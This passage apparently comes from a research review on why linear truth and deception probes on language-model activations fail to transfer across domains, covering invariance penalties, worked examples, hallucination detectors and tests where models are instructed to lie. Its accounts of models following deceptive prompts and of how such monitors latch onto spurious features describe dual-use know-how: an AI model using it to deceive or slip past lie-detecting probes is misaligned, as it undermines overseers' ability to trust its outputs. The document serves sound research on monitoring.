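Training on role-play but choosing directions using the target's labels gave 0.929 and 0.832. Much of the difficulty with these targets therefore came from which directions the original probe used, though finding the best set required the targets' labels. Yoo and Skapars tested one model and one training dataset, using the layer that earlier work had found best for transfer between domains. Their gains show that removing directions can help a deception probe on unseen data, but not that domain identity is the right basis for choosing which ones to remove.

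## Penalising differences between training domains

Concept erasure edits the activations before training. A researcher with domain labels can instead use them to add a penalty to the training objective, one that grows when the probe relies on a feature that behaves differently across domains. In case B of the invented example, the spurious coordinate correlates with truth more strongly in one training domain than in the other, so such a penalty can help where LEACE could not.

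### Four objectives

Let R_d(w) be the average logistic loss of the probe w on domain d. With K domains weighted equally, pooled training minimises (1/K) Σ_d R_d(w).

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every domain at once. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, write it with a map Φ that produces the features and a classifier β that uses them. The goal is to minimise the average loss, subject to β also minimising the loss of each domain separately. Because that problem is hard to solve, the practical version penalises the gradient of each domain's loss instead:

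(1/K) Σ_d [R_d(Φ, β) + λ‖∇_β R_d(Φ, β)‖²].

In a linear truth probe, Φ can be the score w·x and β a multiplier s fixed at 1. The penalty is then the squared derivative of R_d(s·w) with respect to s, which is zero when scaling the scores up or down would not lower that domain's loss. IRM therefore makes a given score represent the same amount of evidence in every domain, so if 2.2 means a 90% chance of truth in one domain, it should mean roughly that in the others.

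Another objective penalises the variance of the losses:

(1/K) Σ_d R_d(w) + λ · Var_d(R_d(w)).

A large penalty weight λ pushes the probe towards the same average loss in every domain. This can be harmful when some domains are harder than others, because the probe can equalise the losses by doing worse on the easier ones.

Worst-domain training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the largest domain loss, max_d R_d(w). It doesn't require the losses to be equal, though several of the hardest domains often end up with the same loss. Since the logistic loss is convex, pooled training would give the same probe under some choice of domain weights, and worst-domain training in effect finds those weights automatically.

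An adversary is a second classifier that tries to predict the domain from the probe's features. The probe first maps each activation to a shorter vector Ax, and training solves

min over A and w, max over v, of [truth loss of w·Ax − λ · domain loss of v on Ax],

where v holds the adversary's parameters. The adversary tries to lower the domain loss and the map A tries to raise it. If the adversary is flexible enough, the features end up with the same distribution in every domain. A linear adversary can enforce only equal means, which is what LEACE does in one step. Like LEACE, it can destroy the truth signal when the share of true statements differs between domains. A class-conditional version avoids this by matching true statements with true ones and false with false.

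### The penalty in the two-coordinate example

A simpler penalty has a solution that can be written down exactly. Let δ_d be the mean activation of the true statements in domain d minus the mean of the false ones, and let δ̄ be its average over domains. Choose w to maximise

w·δ̄ − ½|w|² − (L/2) · Var_d(w·δ_d).

The first term rewards a wide gap between the scores of true and false statements. The second keeps the weights finite, and is the right size for noise with a standard deviation of 1. The last penalises a gap that varies between domains. Setting the derivative to zero gives

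w = (I + L·V)⁻¹ δ̄,

where I is the identity matrix and V is the covariance matrix of δ_d across domains. With L = 0 this is the mean-difference probe.

In case B, δ_d is (2, 4) in one domain and (2, 2) in the other. The average is (2, 3), and only the second coordinate varies, with variance 1. The probe is therefore

w = (2, 3/(1 + L)).

In the held-out domain, where the spurious coordinate has c = −2, true statements score 2 − 6/(1 + L) on average. This is positive when L exceeds 2.

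| L | Probe w | AUROC in the two training domains | AUROC, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3) | 0.999 and 0.975 | 0.06 |
| 1 | (2, 1.5) | 0.998 and 0.976 | 0.29 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 0.994 and 0.971 | 0.50 |
| 5 | (2, 0.5) | 0.980 and 0.957 | 0.75 |
| 20 | (2, 0.14) | 0.947 and 0.935 | 0.89 |
| Very large | (2, 0) | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.92 |

In case C, c is 2 in both domains, so V is zero and the probe stays at (2, 4) whatever the value of L.

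L is harder to choose than it looks from the table. A validation split from the training domains would favour an L near zero, because the spurious coordinate helps prediction there. Holding out one of the two training domains wouldn't work, since the penalty needs at least two domains to compare. Even a third training domain with c = 1.5 wouldn't be enough, because a probe that relies on the spurious coordinate does well there too. To see that L should be large, a researcher needs some reason to expect that the coordinate's relation to the label might reverse.

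The penalty can also do harm, because it reduces the probe's weight on any signal that varies between domains, and the truth signal may vary. Suppose δ_d is (4, 2) in one domain and (2, 2) in the other, so that the truth signal differs in strength while the spurious one stays the same. The probe is then (3/(1 + L), 2). In a new domain where true statements average (1, −1), the probe classifies correctly without a penalty, but its classifications are inverted once L exceeds 0.5. Truth signals are likely to differ in strength in practice, because Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers did much worse on code than on trivia, even when trained on code.

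Pooling the domains already applies a weak form of this penalty. If the spurious coordinate averages 2 for true statements in one domain and 1 in the other, the pooled true statements are more spread out along it, and a classifier that accounts for spread gives it less weight. Linear discriminant analysis, which divides the mean difference by the spread within each class, gives (2, 2.4) in case B, the same as L = ¼. Logistic regression gives nearly the same direction.

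The table below shows what the four objectives do in case B, using a strong penalty where there is one to set.

| Objective | Made equal across domains | Weight on the spurious coordinate, relative to truth | AUROC, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled logistic regression | Nothing | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| IRM | Best multiplier for the scores | 0 | 0.92 |
| Variance of losses | Average loss | 0 | 0.92 |
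| Worst domain | Nothing, in this case | 1 | 0.16 |
| Linear adversary | Mean of the features | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| Flexible adversary | Distribution of the features | 0 | 0.92 |

Worst-domain training fails here because it concentrates on the domain with c = 1, where the spurious coordinate still helps, though less than in the other domain. The best probe for the c = 1 domain alone is (2, 2). That probe has a lower loss on the other domain, so training settles on it. Reweighting the training domains can't protect a probe against a relation that appears in none of them.

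### How many domains the penalty needs

The example has one spurious coordinate and two training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed a general version with many truth features and many spurious ones, where each domain has its own relation between the spurious features and the label. They assumed normally distributed noise and unlimited examples, so any failure would be caused by the objective rather than by scarce data.

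For linear classifiers, they found that if there are more training domains than spurious features, then under mild conditions any non-trivial solution of IRM ignores the spurious features. If there are at least as many spurious features as domains, the solution uses some of them and has a lower training loss than the classifier that uses truth alone.

With too few training domains, a combination of spurious features can look invariant even if each feature varies. Suppose the example has a second spurious coordinate, and the two average 2 and 1 for true statements in the first domain, and 1 and 2 in the second. Their sum averages 3 in both domains, so neither IRM nor the gap penalty penalises it, and both return the pooled probe (2, 3, 3). This probe's AUROC is above 0.999 in training but about 0.001 in a domain where both spurious coordinates average −2. Adding a third training domain in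 which both average 2 would show that the sum varies, because it averages 4 there. In general, each domain after the first adds one equation that a spurious combination must satisfy to look invariant, so E domains and n spurious features leave n + 1 − E such combinations.

Nobody knows how many spurious features a model's activations contain, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expected complex, high-dimensional data to have far more of them than domains. Liu and colleagues' 41 training datasets could rule out at most 40 spurious features. If there were 100, 60 combinations that look invariant would remain. The effective number of domains is probably below 41, because two datasets built in the same way may share the same spurious relations, and then the second rules out nothing new.

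More flexible classifiers do worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a non-linear classifier that matches the ideal invariant classifier on nearly all the training data and behaves like a pooled classifier everywhere else. The IRM penalty is nearly the same for both the constructed and the ideal classifier, yet the constructed one gets almost everything wrong where the spurious relations reverse. The loss-variance penalty and similar proposals have the same limits. This failure affects the small neural networks common in hallucination detection, but not linear probes.

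Later work found further problems with the practical version of IRM, which penalises the gradient of a linear classifier. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found that this version can miss invariance that the full formulation would capture, and can then generalise worse than pooling. They also described it as extremely fragile to sampling, which matters for probes trained on a few hundred statements per dataset. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that how many examples each approach needs, compared with the other, depends on how the data were generated. That fits the contrast between cases B and C, where only the way the spurious feature arises determines whether there is a difference between domains to penalise.

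### Plain pooling on image benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), tested whether such methods help when every method gets the same tuning. They compared nine training methods on seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. In each collection, they hid each domain in turn and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings per method for each hidden domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

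They also varied how they chose the settings, which mattered as much as the method. The table gives average accuracy over the seven collections, and separately for Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours predict the label in some domains but are misleading in another.

| Method | All seven, settings chosen on training domains | All seven, chosen on the test domain | Colored MNIST, chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, chosen on the test domain |
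|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Worst domain | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| Adversary | 66.4% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| Class-conditional adversary | 66.1% | 68.7% | 51.9% | 62.0% |

No method beat pooling by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. The pooled networks also beat the best published results on four of the collections, which the paper attributes to larger networks, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning.

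IRM had a large advantage only on Colored MNIST, the collection most like case B, and only when the researchers chose the settings using labels from the test domain. The advantage disappeared when they chose the settings on the training domains, as we would expect from the table for the invented example.

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by leaving out one training domain at a time, pooling's average accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.8%. Most of the drop came from Colored MNIST, where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for choosing settings leaves only one for training. This nested rotation is therefore sensible for a truth probe with dozens of datasets but a poor idea with three or four.

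These results may not fully carry over to truth probes. The networks learned their own features from the images, whereas a probe works with fixed activations. In most of the collections, the domain changed how the pictures looked but not what predicted the label, so there were few spurious relations for the penalties to suppress. Truth datasets may contain more of them. Still, the results are a good reason to compare any penalty against a well-tuned pooled probe before crediting it with a gain.

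### What hallucination detectors have tried instead

Very little of this work has been applied to truth probes, and there appear to be no tests of IRM, a loss-variance penalty or worst-domain training on one. Researchers who want hallucination detectors to transfer have mostly changed the detector's inputs instead.

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*. They trained each detector on one of six datasets, covering trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, conversation and mathematics, and tested it on the other five. The table gives the range of average AUROC over four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

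| Detector | What it reads | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations | 0.52 to 0.53 |
| Mean-difference probe | Activations | 0.56 |
| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.57 to 0.58 |
| PRISM | Activations under a special prompt | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| ICR probe | One number per layer | 0.74 to 0.75 |
| SpikeScore | Changes in SAPLMA's output over a dialogue | 0.75 to 0.79 |

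The ordinary probes did worse than several methods that need no training, the best of which reached about 0.70. This agrees with *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), which reports that both linear probes and more elaborate detectors perform close to chance outside their training distribution.

*Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) introduces PRISM, which puts the text into a prompt chosen to make the model's activations reflect truthfulness more strongly and more consistently across domains. Deng and colleagues combined it with SAPLMA's classifier, so the gain of about 0.13 over plain SAPLMA comes from the prompt. Poulis and colleagues similarly found that an instruction about truth improved transfer from arithmetic to facts.

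SpikeScore, the method that Deng and colleagues proposed, continues the conversation after the model's answer with follow-up questions, up to 20 turns in all. SAPLMA scores each turn. If Sₖ is the score at turn k, then

SpikeScore = the largest value of |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|.

If the scores on successive turns are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the absolute changes between them add up to 1.3. For scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, they add up to only 0.2. The idea is that a model is more likely to contradict itself as the conversation goes on if it has made something up.

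Two properties of SpikeScore's formula, neither of which requires domain labels, may explain why it works with a classifier that barely transfers. Adding a constant to every score leaves SpikeScore unchanged, so a uniform shift does no harm. Replacing every score S with 1 − S also leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't matter if the classifier ranks false answers above true ones.

SpikeScore also doesn't measure truth directly, so a model that holds to a misconception for 20 turns would produce no spike. The trained classifier contributes less than one might expect, since SpikeScore still averaged 0.72 to 0.76 when SAPLMA was replaced by a score of the model's reasoning that needs no training. SpikeScore has to generate a long dialogue for every answer it checks, yet its lead over the ICR probe of Zhang and colleagues was clear in only two of the four models, at about 0.04. In the other two,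 it was 0.01 or less.

All these detectors were trained on a single dataset, so the comparison could not have included any of the four objectives, each of which requires at least two domains.

### Aligning the training and test domains

A different approach uses unlabelled activations from the test domain. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *TruthPrInt*, studied models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. They trained a small neural network to predict such a mistake from the activation at the token just before the object's name. To make it transfer, they aligned the two domains as follows:

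1. In each domain separately, subtract the mean activation and scale every activation to length 1.
2. In each domain, find the directions along which the activations vary most. Let the columns of B_train and B_test be these directions.
3. Represent a training activation x by B_trainᵀx, and train the detector on these shorter vectors.
4. Represent a test activation x by B_trainᵀB_test B_testᵀx, which keeps only the part of x within the test domain's main directions and expresses it in the training domain's coordinates.

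Duan and colleagues reported that the aligned detector still raised few false alarms when both the images and the model changed between training and testing. The original activations had transferred poorly in that setting.

The first step removes a uniform shift, as per-domain centring does. The rest of the method assumes that the information about hallucination lies in the directions of greatest variance, and that these directions overlap between domains. If the two sets of directions were perpendicular, every test activation would map to zero. Yoo and Skapars's results on deception cast some doubt on the first assumption. On their two harder targets, the highest-variance directions transferred much worse than an equal number, about 15, chosen with the target's labels. Using the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily worked no better than using all of them.

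The method also differs from the four objectives because it needs a batch of test activations. It can therefore adapt a detector to a domain only after activations from that domain are available.

### The nearest direct test

Joint training in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* already did well on every domain in the training pool without a penalty, so testing whether a penalty helps requires a domain left out of training.

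Fomin ran that kind of test for malicious prompts. He trained a classifier on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out one dataset at a time, against an adversary trained to identify the dataset. Overall accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by about 13 points on one dataset of hidden instructions and fell by 9 on a set of attempts to extract a password. He found no setting that both raised overall accuracy and was stable across random seeds, though his search was not exhaustive.

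Only one of Fomin's remedies had a consistently positive effect, and he tried it on another model, Gemma-3-27B. He used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as many features that are mostly zero, and switched off 22 features whose weight in the classifier depended heavily on a particular dataset. This raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The other remedies he tried on the Llama model did no better than the adversary. Weighting the datasets equally lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered it by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Fomin concluded that the directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack.

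Some of that overlap comes from how he assembled the data. Of his 17 datasets, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for most of them the label can be inferred from the dataset alone. An adversary that removes information about the dataset therefore also removes much of the information about the label. This is the most extreme form of the problem of unequal shares of true statements. He did not try a class-conditional adversary, which might have avoided it.

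We can therefore infer little from his result about how an adversary would do on truth datasets that each contain both true and false statements. The datasets in Liu and colleagues' collection do contain both, and linear probes take so little compute that all four objectives could be run on the collection, leaving out each task in turn and choosing the penalty strength on the remaining tasks.

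## Whether an invariant probe tracks truth

A penalty on differences between domains can only affect features whose relation to truth changes between training domains. In case C of the invented example, the spurious coordinate behaved the same way in both domains, and no method removed it. Real statements may have several spurious features that are similarly stable across domains. The most likely candidates are how probable the text is, what most people believe, what the prompt asks for, and what a knowledgeable person would say.

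### The argument from identical outputs

The argument that invariance cannot single out truth has four steps:

1. Training uses only activations, labels and marks that identify each example's environment.
2. Some rival feature has the same value as truth on every training example in every environment.
3. A probe that outputs the rival and a probe that outputs truth therefore give identical outputs throughout training. Any loss that depends only on outputs, labels and environments has the same value for both.
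4. If training favours one of them anyway, the reason lies elsewhere, mainly in how strongly the activations represent each feature.

The third step covers the logistic loss, worst-domain training and the IRM penalty. It also covers the penalty on disagreement between paraphrases, because paraphrases are just more training examples.

The second step is an assumption about the data, and some datasets clearly satisfy it. In the subject-transfer test of *Rift*, for instance, the role-play template matched the label in every subject. In its tests of transfer between model families, mean AUROC was 0.933 when only the model family changed and 0.821 when the way of eliciting lies also changed, so the shared format probably accounts for part of the transfer.

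A calculation illustrates the fourth step. Suppose truth moves one coordinate by ±1 and the rival feature moves another by ±b, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in each. If the two features agree throughout training, the mean-difference probe is (2, 2b). On new statements where the rival always disagrees with truth, true statements have an average score of 2 − 2b², so the probe ranks true statements above false ones on average only if b is below 1.

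| Strength of the rival, b | AUROC in training | AUROC where the rival is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.995 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

The last row is case C, in which the probe combines both features in proportion to their strength. A probe with a weak rival feature mixed in can therefore still do fairly well on a test designed to expose that feature.

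The argument has a gap, because a feature can match truth on every example while its strength in the activations varies. An invariance penalty can use this variation to separate the feature from truth, as it did in case B, but it may suppress truth instead if truth's strength varies more than the feature's.

### Consistency conditions without labels

Instead of using labels, CCS trains a probe to give opposite verdicts to the two members of a contrast pair, a condition that truth satisfies. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies this condition equally well.

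The proof takes two lines. Let h be any such feature, with value 0 or 1, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe's answer to each question is h, and no probe can have a lower loss.

A second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to give the same answers as any other classifier g, with the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from g's, the new probe replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The theorem requires a small correction to CCS, because the confidence term in the original loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. For example, changing p⁺ and p⁻ from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues used a symmetrical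 version, in which this change does not affect the loss.

The theorems establish that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. When data is scarce, restricting probes to be linear rules out few of them, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can produce almost any pattern of answers to a few hundred questions. The probe CCS finds depends on what stands out in the activations, much as in step 4.

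The researchers tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, by adding "Banana" to half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised probes' accuracy at predicting the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. CRC-TPC and k-means clustering mostly predicted the added word, and many of the 50 CCS probes trained from random starting points predicted it with 100% accuracy. When the prompt instead contained the opinion of a character called Alice, the unsupervised probes predicted her opinion.

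A subtler version implied Alice's opinion through worked examples instead of stating it. In the examples, she classified topics correctly except for companies, where she always gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers on company texts while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting point. CRC-TPC and k-means mostly still gave the correct topic.

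Farquhar and colleagues concluded that stricter consistency conditions would probably not solve the problem, because a simulated character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They cautioned that in the test with stated opinions, a probe might detect whether "positive" or "negative" matched an earlier word in the prompt without representing Alice's belief.

Using several prompt templates per dataset did not systematically improve the unsupervised methods. Logistic regression with labels did well in all of these experiments, as expected, since the labels were unrelated to the added word or opinion. A probe trained with labels may still learn a feature other than truth if that feature also matches the labels.

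### Likelihood and unfamiliar text

True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, so a truth probe might track probability. Negated sentences can separate the two. "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false, but a model may find it fairly probable because the two names often occur together. In LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found that log-probability correlated with truth at −0.63 on negated city sentences and −0.89 on negated Spanish translations. Truth probes often still worked on these datasets, whereas a probe that tracked only likelihood would have ranked the false sentences higher.

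This rules out likelihood as the whole explanation, but it may still contribute, and a later test found more reliance on it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* applied three tests to eight existing probes. In one, the prompt contains a scoring rule that rewards false answers, followed by several questions answered falsely. The model then assigns a higher probability to a false answer to the next question than to the true one. Many of the probes strongly tracked likelihood or obedience to instructions, and each failed at least one test. The scoring rule also implies that answers should be false, so this test doesn't fully separate likelihood from obedience to the prompt.

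*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* examines whether the truth signal itself fades when a text looks unlike the model's training data. It measures unfamiliarity by perplexity,

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)],

where u₁ to u_N are the tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. In OLMo, a model with public training data, perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with a measure of how often a text's short word sequences occur in that data.

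The researchers altered statements from four datasets in several ways:

- They made one to five character edits in each statement, as typing errors would.
- They inserted stray punctuation marks, at most every five characters.
- They reordered clauses in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- They translated statements into French and Spanish.
- They negated statements, which reversed the labels.

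They then compared a linear probe, a small neural network, and a method that asks the model whether each statement is correct, in ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On unaltered, simple true-false statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and it fell fastest for the method that asks the model.

To summarise each decline, the researchers fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity. These are the slopes for the linear probe:

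| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.42 | −1.89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −2.14 | −3.35 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.52 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The slopes are useful only for comparison. The researchers call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be larger than 1 in size. Gemma-3-4B's zero slopes also have standard errors of zero. If its AUROC never changed under any alteration, the linear probe may have failed to train, rather than the model being perfectly robust. The larger Llama model had the steeper decline, which counts against the hope that scale makes truth easier to read from unfamiliar text. When the researchers asked the models directly, however, the 70B model's answers declined less than the 8B model's on every dataset except TruthfulQA.

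Perplexity doesn't explain every result, since translation lowered AUROC without measurably raising perplexity. Restricting MMLU to questions that the model answered correctly raised AUROC but left the rate of decline about the same, so the model's ignorance of the answers isn't the main cause. Some of the decline may come from lost content, because a typo in a chemical symbol or a city's name can remove the information that makes a statement true.

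The researchers retrained and retested their probes on each altered version, so they measured whether true and false statements remained separable, not whether a probe transferred. Any loss of separability limits what invariance methods can achieve, because a linear probe can't recover a distinction that is no longer linearly readable. Negation left AUROC unchanged for both probes, but this doesn't rule out reliance on likelihood, since a probe that relied on it could reverse its sign when retrained. The decline with perplexity may mean that the model represents truth less clearly in unfamiliar text, or that the probes rely partly on true statements sounding more familiar, a difference that shrinks when typing errors make every statement sound strange.

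### Common beliefs

Nearly everyone believes that Paris is in France, so simple facts can't show whether a probe tracks truth or common belief. TruthfulQA is a better test because many of its wrong answers are popular misconceptions. The small neural network in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on it, so the activations carry information that distinguishes correct answers from these misconceptions. But that probe was trained on TruthfulQA's own labels. Liu and colleagues' probes also did well on held-out TruthfulQA questions but fell almost to chance on other tasks, which suggests that they had learned something particular to that dataset.

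The wording of the prompt made a large difference to the accuracy of probes trained without labels. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla TruthfulQA questions with a plain prompt, with an instruction to answer literally and avoid myths, and with the same instruction attributed to a Professor Smith. The probes were inaccurate with the plain prompt and improved with the instruction, whether or not it was attributed to the professor. The differences were less systematic in other models.

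Farquhar and colleagues regarded these prompt differences as irrelevant to truth and took the result as evidence that the methods weren't detecting truth. But the instruction may make the model represent the correct answer more strongly relative to the popular one, which corresponds to lowering b relative to 1 in the calculation above. In that case, the choice of prompt affects which feature the probe finds, and averaging over plain prompts wouldn't have the same effect as the instruction.

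### What the prompt asks for

An assistant trained to be helpful usually receives requests for correct answers, so truth and obedience agree in most data. Instructions to deceive pull them apart. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements as "True" or "False" under three prompts. One described an honest assistant, one was neutral, and one described a dishonest assistant that must assess the statement incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the share of factually correct answers was:

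| Model | Neutral | Truthful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 97.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2% | 99.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 96.1% | 92.2% |

Long and colleagues wrote that all the models readily follow deceptive instructions, but in their table Mistral-7B mostly kept giving correct answers. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B for their internal analysis, and both of these models did usually reverse their answers.

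Long and colleagues trained probes on the activation just before the answer to predict whether the model would output "True" or "False". The probes predicted the output well under all three prompts, most accurately around layer 14 in the Llama model and layer 21 in the Gemma model. They inferred that the model preserves the factual signal and that later layers reverse the answer, but acknowledged that probes can't prove this causally.

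The probe results don't show whether the probes read the truth or the model's planned output. The researchers trained a separate probe for each prompt, with the model's output as the label. Under the truthful prompt, the output matches the truth on almost every simple statement. Under the deceptive prompt, it is nearly always the opposite of the truth in the Llama model. A probe trained under the deceptive prompt could predict the output by reading the planned answer, or by reading the truth and reversing it. It would be better to train a probe under the truthful prompt and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one. If its AUROC against the truth labels were near 1, the probe would have learned truth, and if it were near 0, the probe would have learned the output.

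*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports this kind of transfer for a hidden bit, and one probe did invert until its training data included the missing context. A similar cause may explain why probes trained on factual truth transfer poorly to sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*.

Long and colleagues also compared the prompts using sparse autoencoder features. The truthful and neutral prompts produced similar features, while the deceptive prompt produced different ones, with the sharpest change around layers 10 to 15 of the Llama model on city statements. These features could indicate that the model has been instructed to lie, so a probe trained to distinguish honest answers from instructed lies could rely on them and ignore whether each statement is true.

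A request can also work indirectly, by giving the model a character to play. The second test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gives the model a persona with a private false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", without specifying whether the persona would say so. The model can therefore follow the instruction and still give the true answer, which separates the persona's belief from obedience. The third test uses formatting instructions to separate truth from obedience.

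### Datasets with a stronger feature than truth

According to step 4, if labels don't determine which feature a probe learns, it should learn whichever one the activations represent most strongly. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In their setup, a researcher has unlabelled examples of a hard task and labelled examples of an easy one. The easy examples were statements that one number is larger than another.

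Their first dataset pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one for each school mathematics problem. The researchers added a distracting feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. In one version, the prompt included a professor's answer that agreed with that solution. In the others, the solution had extra punctuation or a different tense. The second dataset, LIAR, contains political claims labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. The third, Civil Comments, contains readers' comments that may be toxic, sexually explicit or both.

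They compared the following methods, along with baselines and versions trained on the hard task's own labels:

| Method | How it uses the data |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | Puts the model's earlier answers in the prompt as worked examples, over several rounds |
| CCS and CRC-TPC | Train on unlabelled contrast pairs from the hard task |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Trains on the labelled number comparisons only |
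| Combined probe | Minimises a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and the labelled loss on the easy one |
| Ensemble | Adds the scores of 128 or 256 random directions or principal components |

The two proposed remedies are the combined probe and the ensemble. The combined probe was meant to use unlabelled data to find the features that matter in the hard task, and the easy labels to exclude the spurious ones. The ensemble was meant to include at least one direction that corresponds to truth. Some ensembles gave each direction a weight of +1 or −1 so that it agreed with the others on most examples. Others weighted directions by their AUROC on the easy task, and so used both remedies.

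The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different tense by less than 2. The researchers attributed these differences to how strongly the model represents each feature. That fits step 4, but they inferred the strengths from the same accuracy drops the strengths are supposed to explain.

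On LIAR, although the prompt explicitly asked whether a claim was factually correct, every tested method except the ensembles of principal components matched the labels for political leaning better than those for correctness. On Civil Comments, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better. The researchers concluded that both remedies sometimes reduced the problem but neither did so reliably.

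Cluster normalisation also gave no appreciable gain on the mathematics problems with the professor's answer, although it had worked well with two random words. A likely reason is that the professor's number changes between problems, so the distraction doesn't produce two distinct clusters.

In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good truth score should vary widely on the solutions and stay near the middle on the opinions. They measured the share of the total variance that came from within the mathematics scores, which is 50% if both sets of scores have the same distribution and approaches 100% for an ideal method. Every method that lacked labels for the task stayed below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Scores that vary about as much on opinions as on mathematics suggest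 a feature broader than truth, perhaps agreement or plausibility.

These failures concern methods that have no labels for the target task. A researcher who has such labels can use them to distinguish truth from a rival that fits equally well.

### Adding examples where the rival is wrong

The natural reply to the argument is to make step 2 false, by adding environments where truth and the rival disagree. In the calculation above, let the rival have strength b = 2 and let it be wrong on a share q of the training examples. The mean-difference probe is then proportional to (1, 2(1 − 2q)). On statements where the rival is wrong, true statements score

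1 − 4(1 − 2q)

on average, which is positive only if q exceeds 37.5%. Linear discriminant analysis needs about 14%. A handful of counterexamples in a large pool would therefore do little. If the researcher marks the disagreeing examples as a separate environment and gives the two environments equal weight, the mean-difference probe puts no weight on the rival. Case C has become case A.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* provides the best evidence for this reply. Its new probe was trained on data that included prompts telling the model to answer wrongly. Those prompts targeted only obedience, but the probe passed the tests for obedience, likelihood and persona belief. The likelihood result may be partly because an instruction to answer wrongly also makes the wrong answer more likely, so the same examples separate truth from likelihood. The persona belief result is more surprising, since no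 training example was designed to separate persona belief from truth. One set of counterexamples can apparently make a probe less likely to track more than one alternative to truth, though the same researchers built the probe and all three tests.

The persona dataset in that study leaves open another explanation, that a probe tracks what the assistant would normally say rather than what is true. The researchers sampled five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary assistant role and discarded the question if the assistant disagreed with the accepted facts. They then defined a lie as an answer that contradicts the assistant's usual belief. This was reasonable because they wanted to know whether a probe can recover what the model demonstrably knows. But the assistant's usual answer is true for every remaining question, so a probe that tracked that answer could score perfectly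 on this dataset and still miss every error the assistant makes sincerely.

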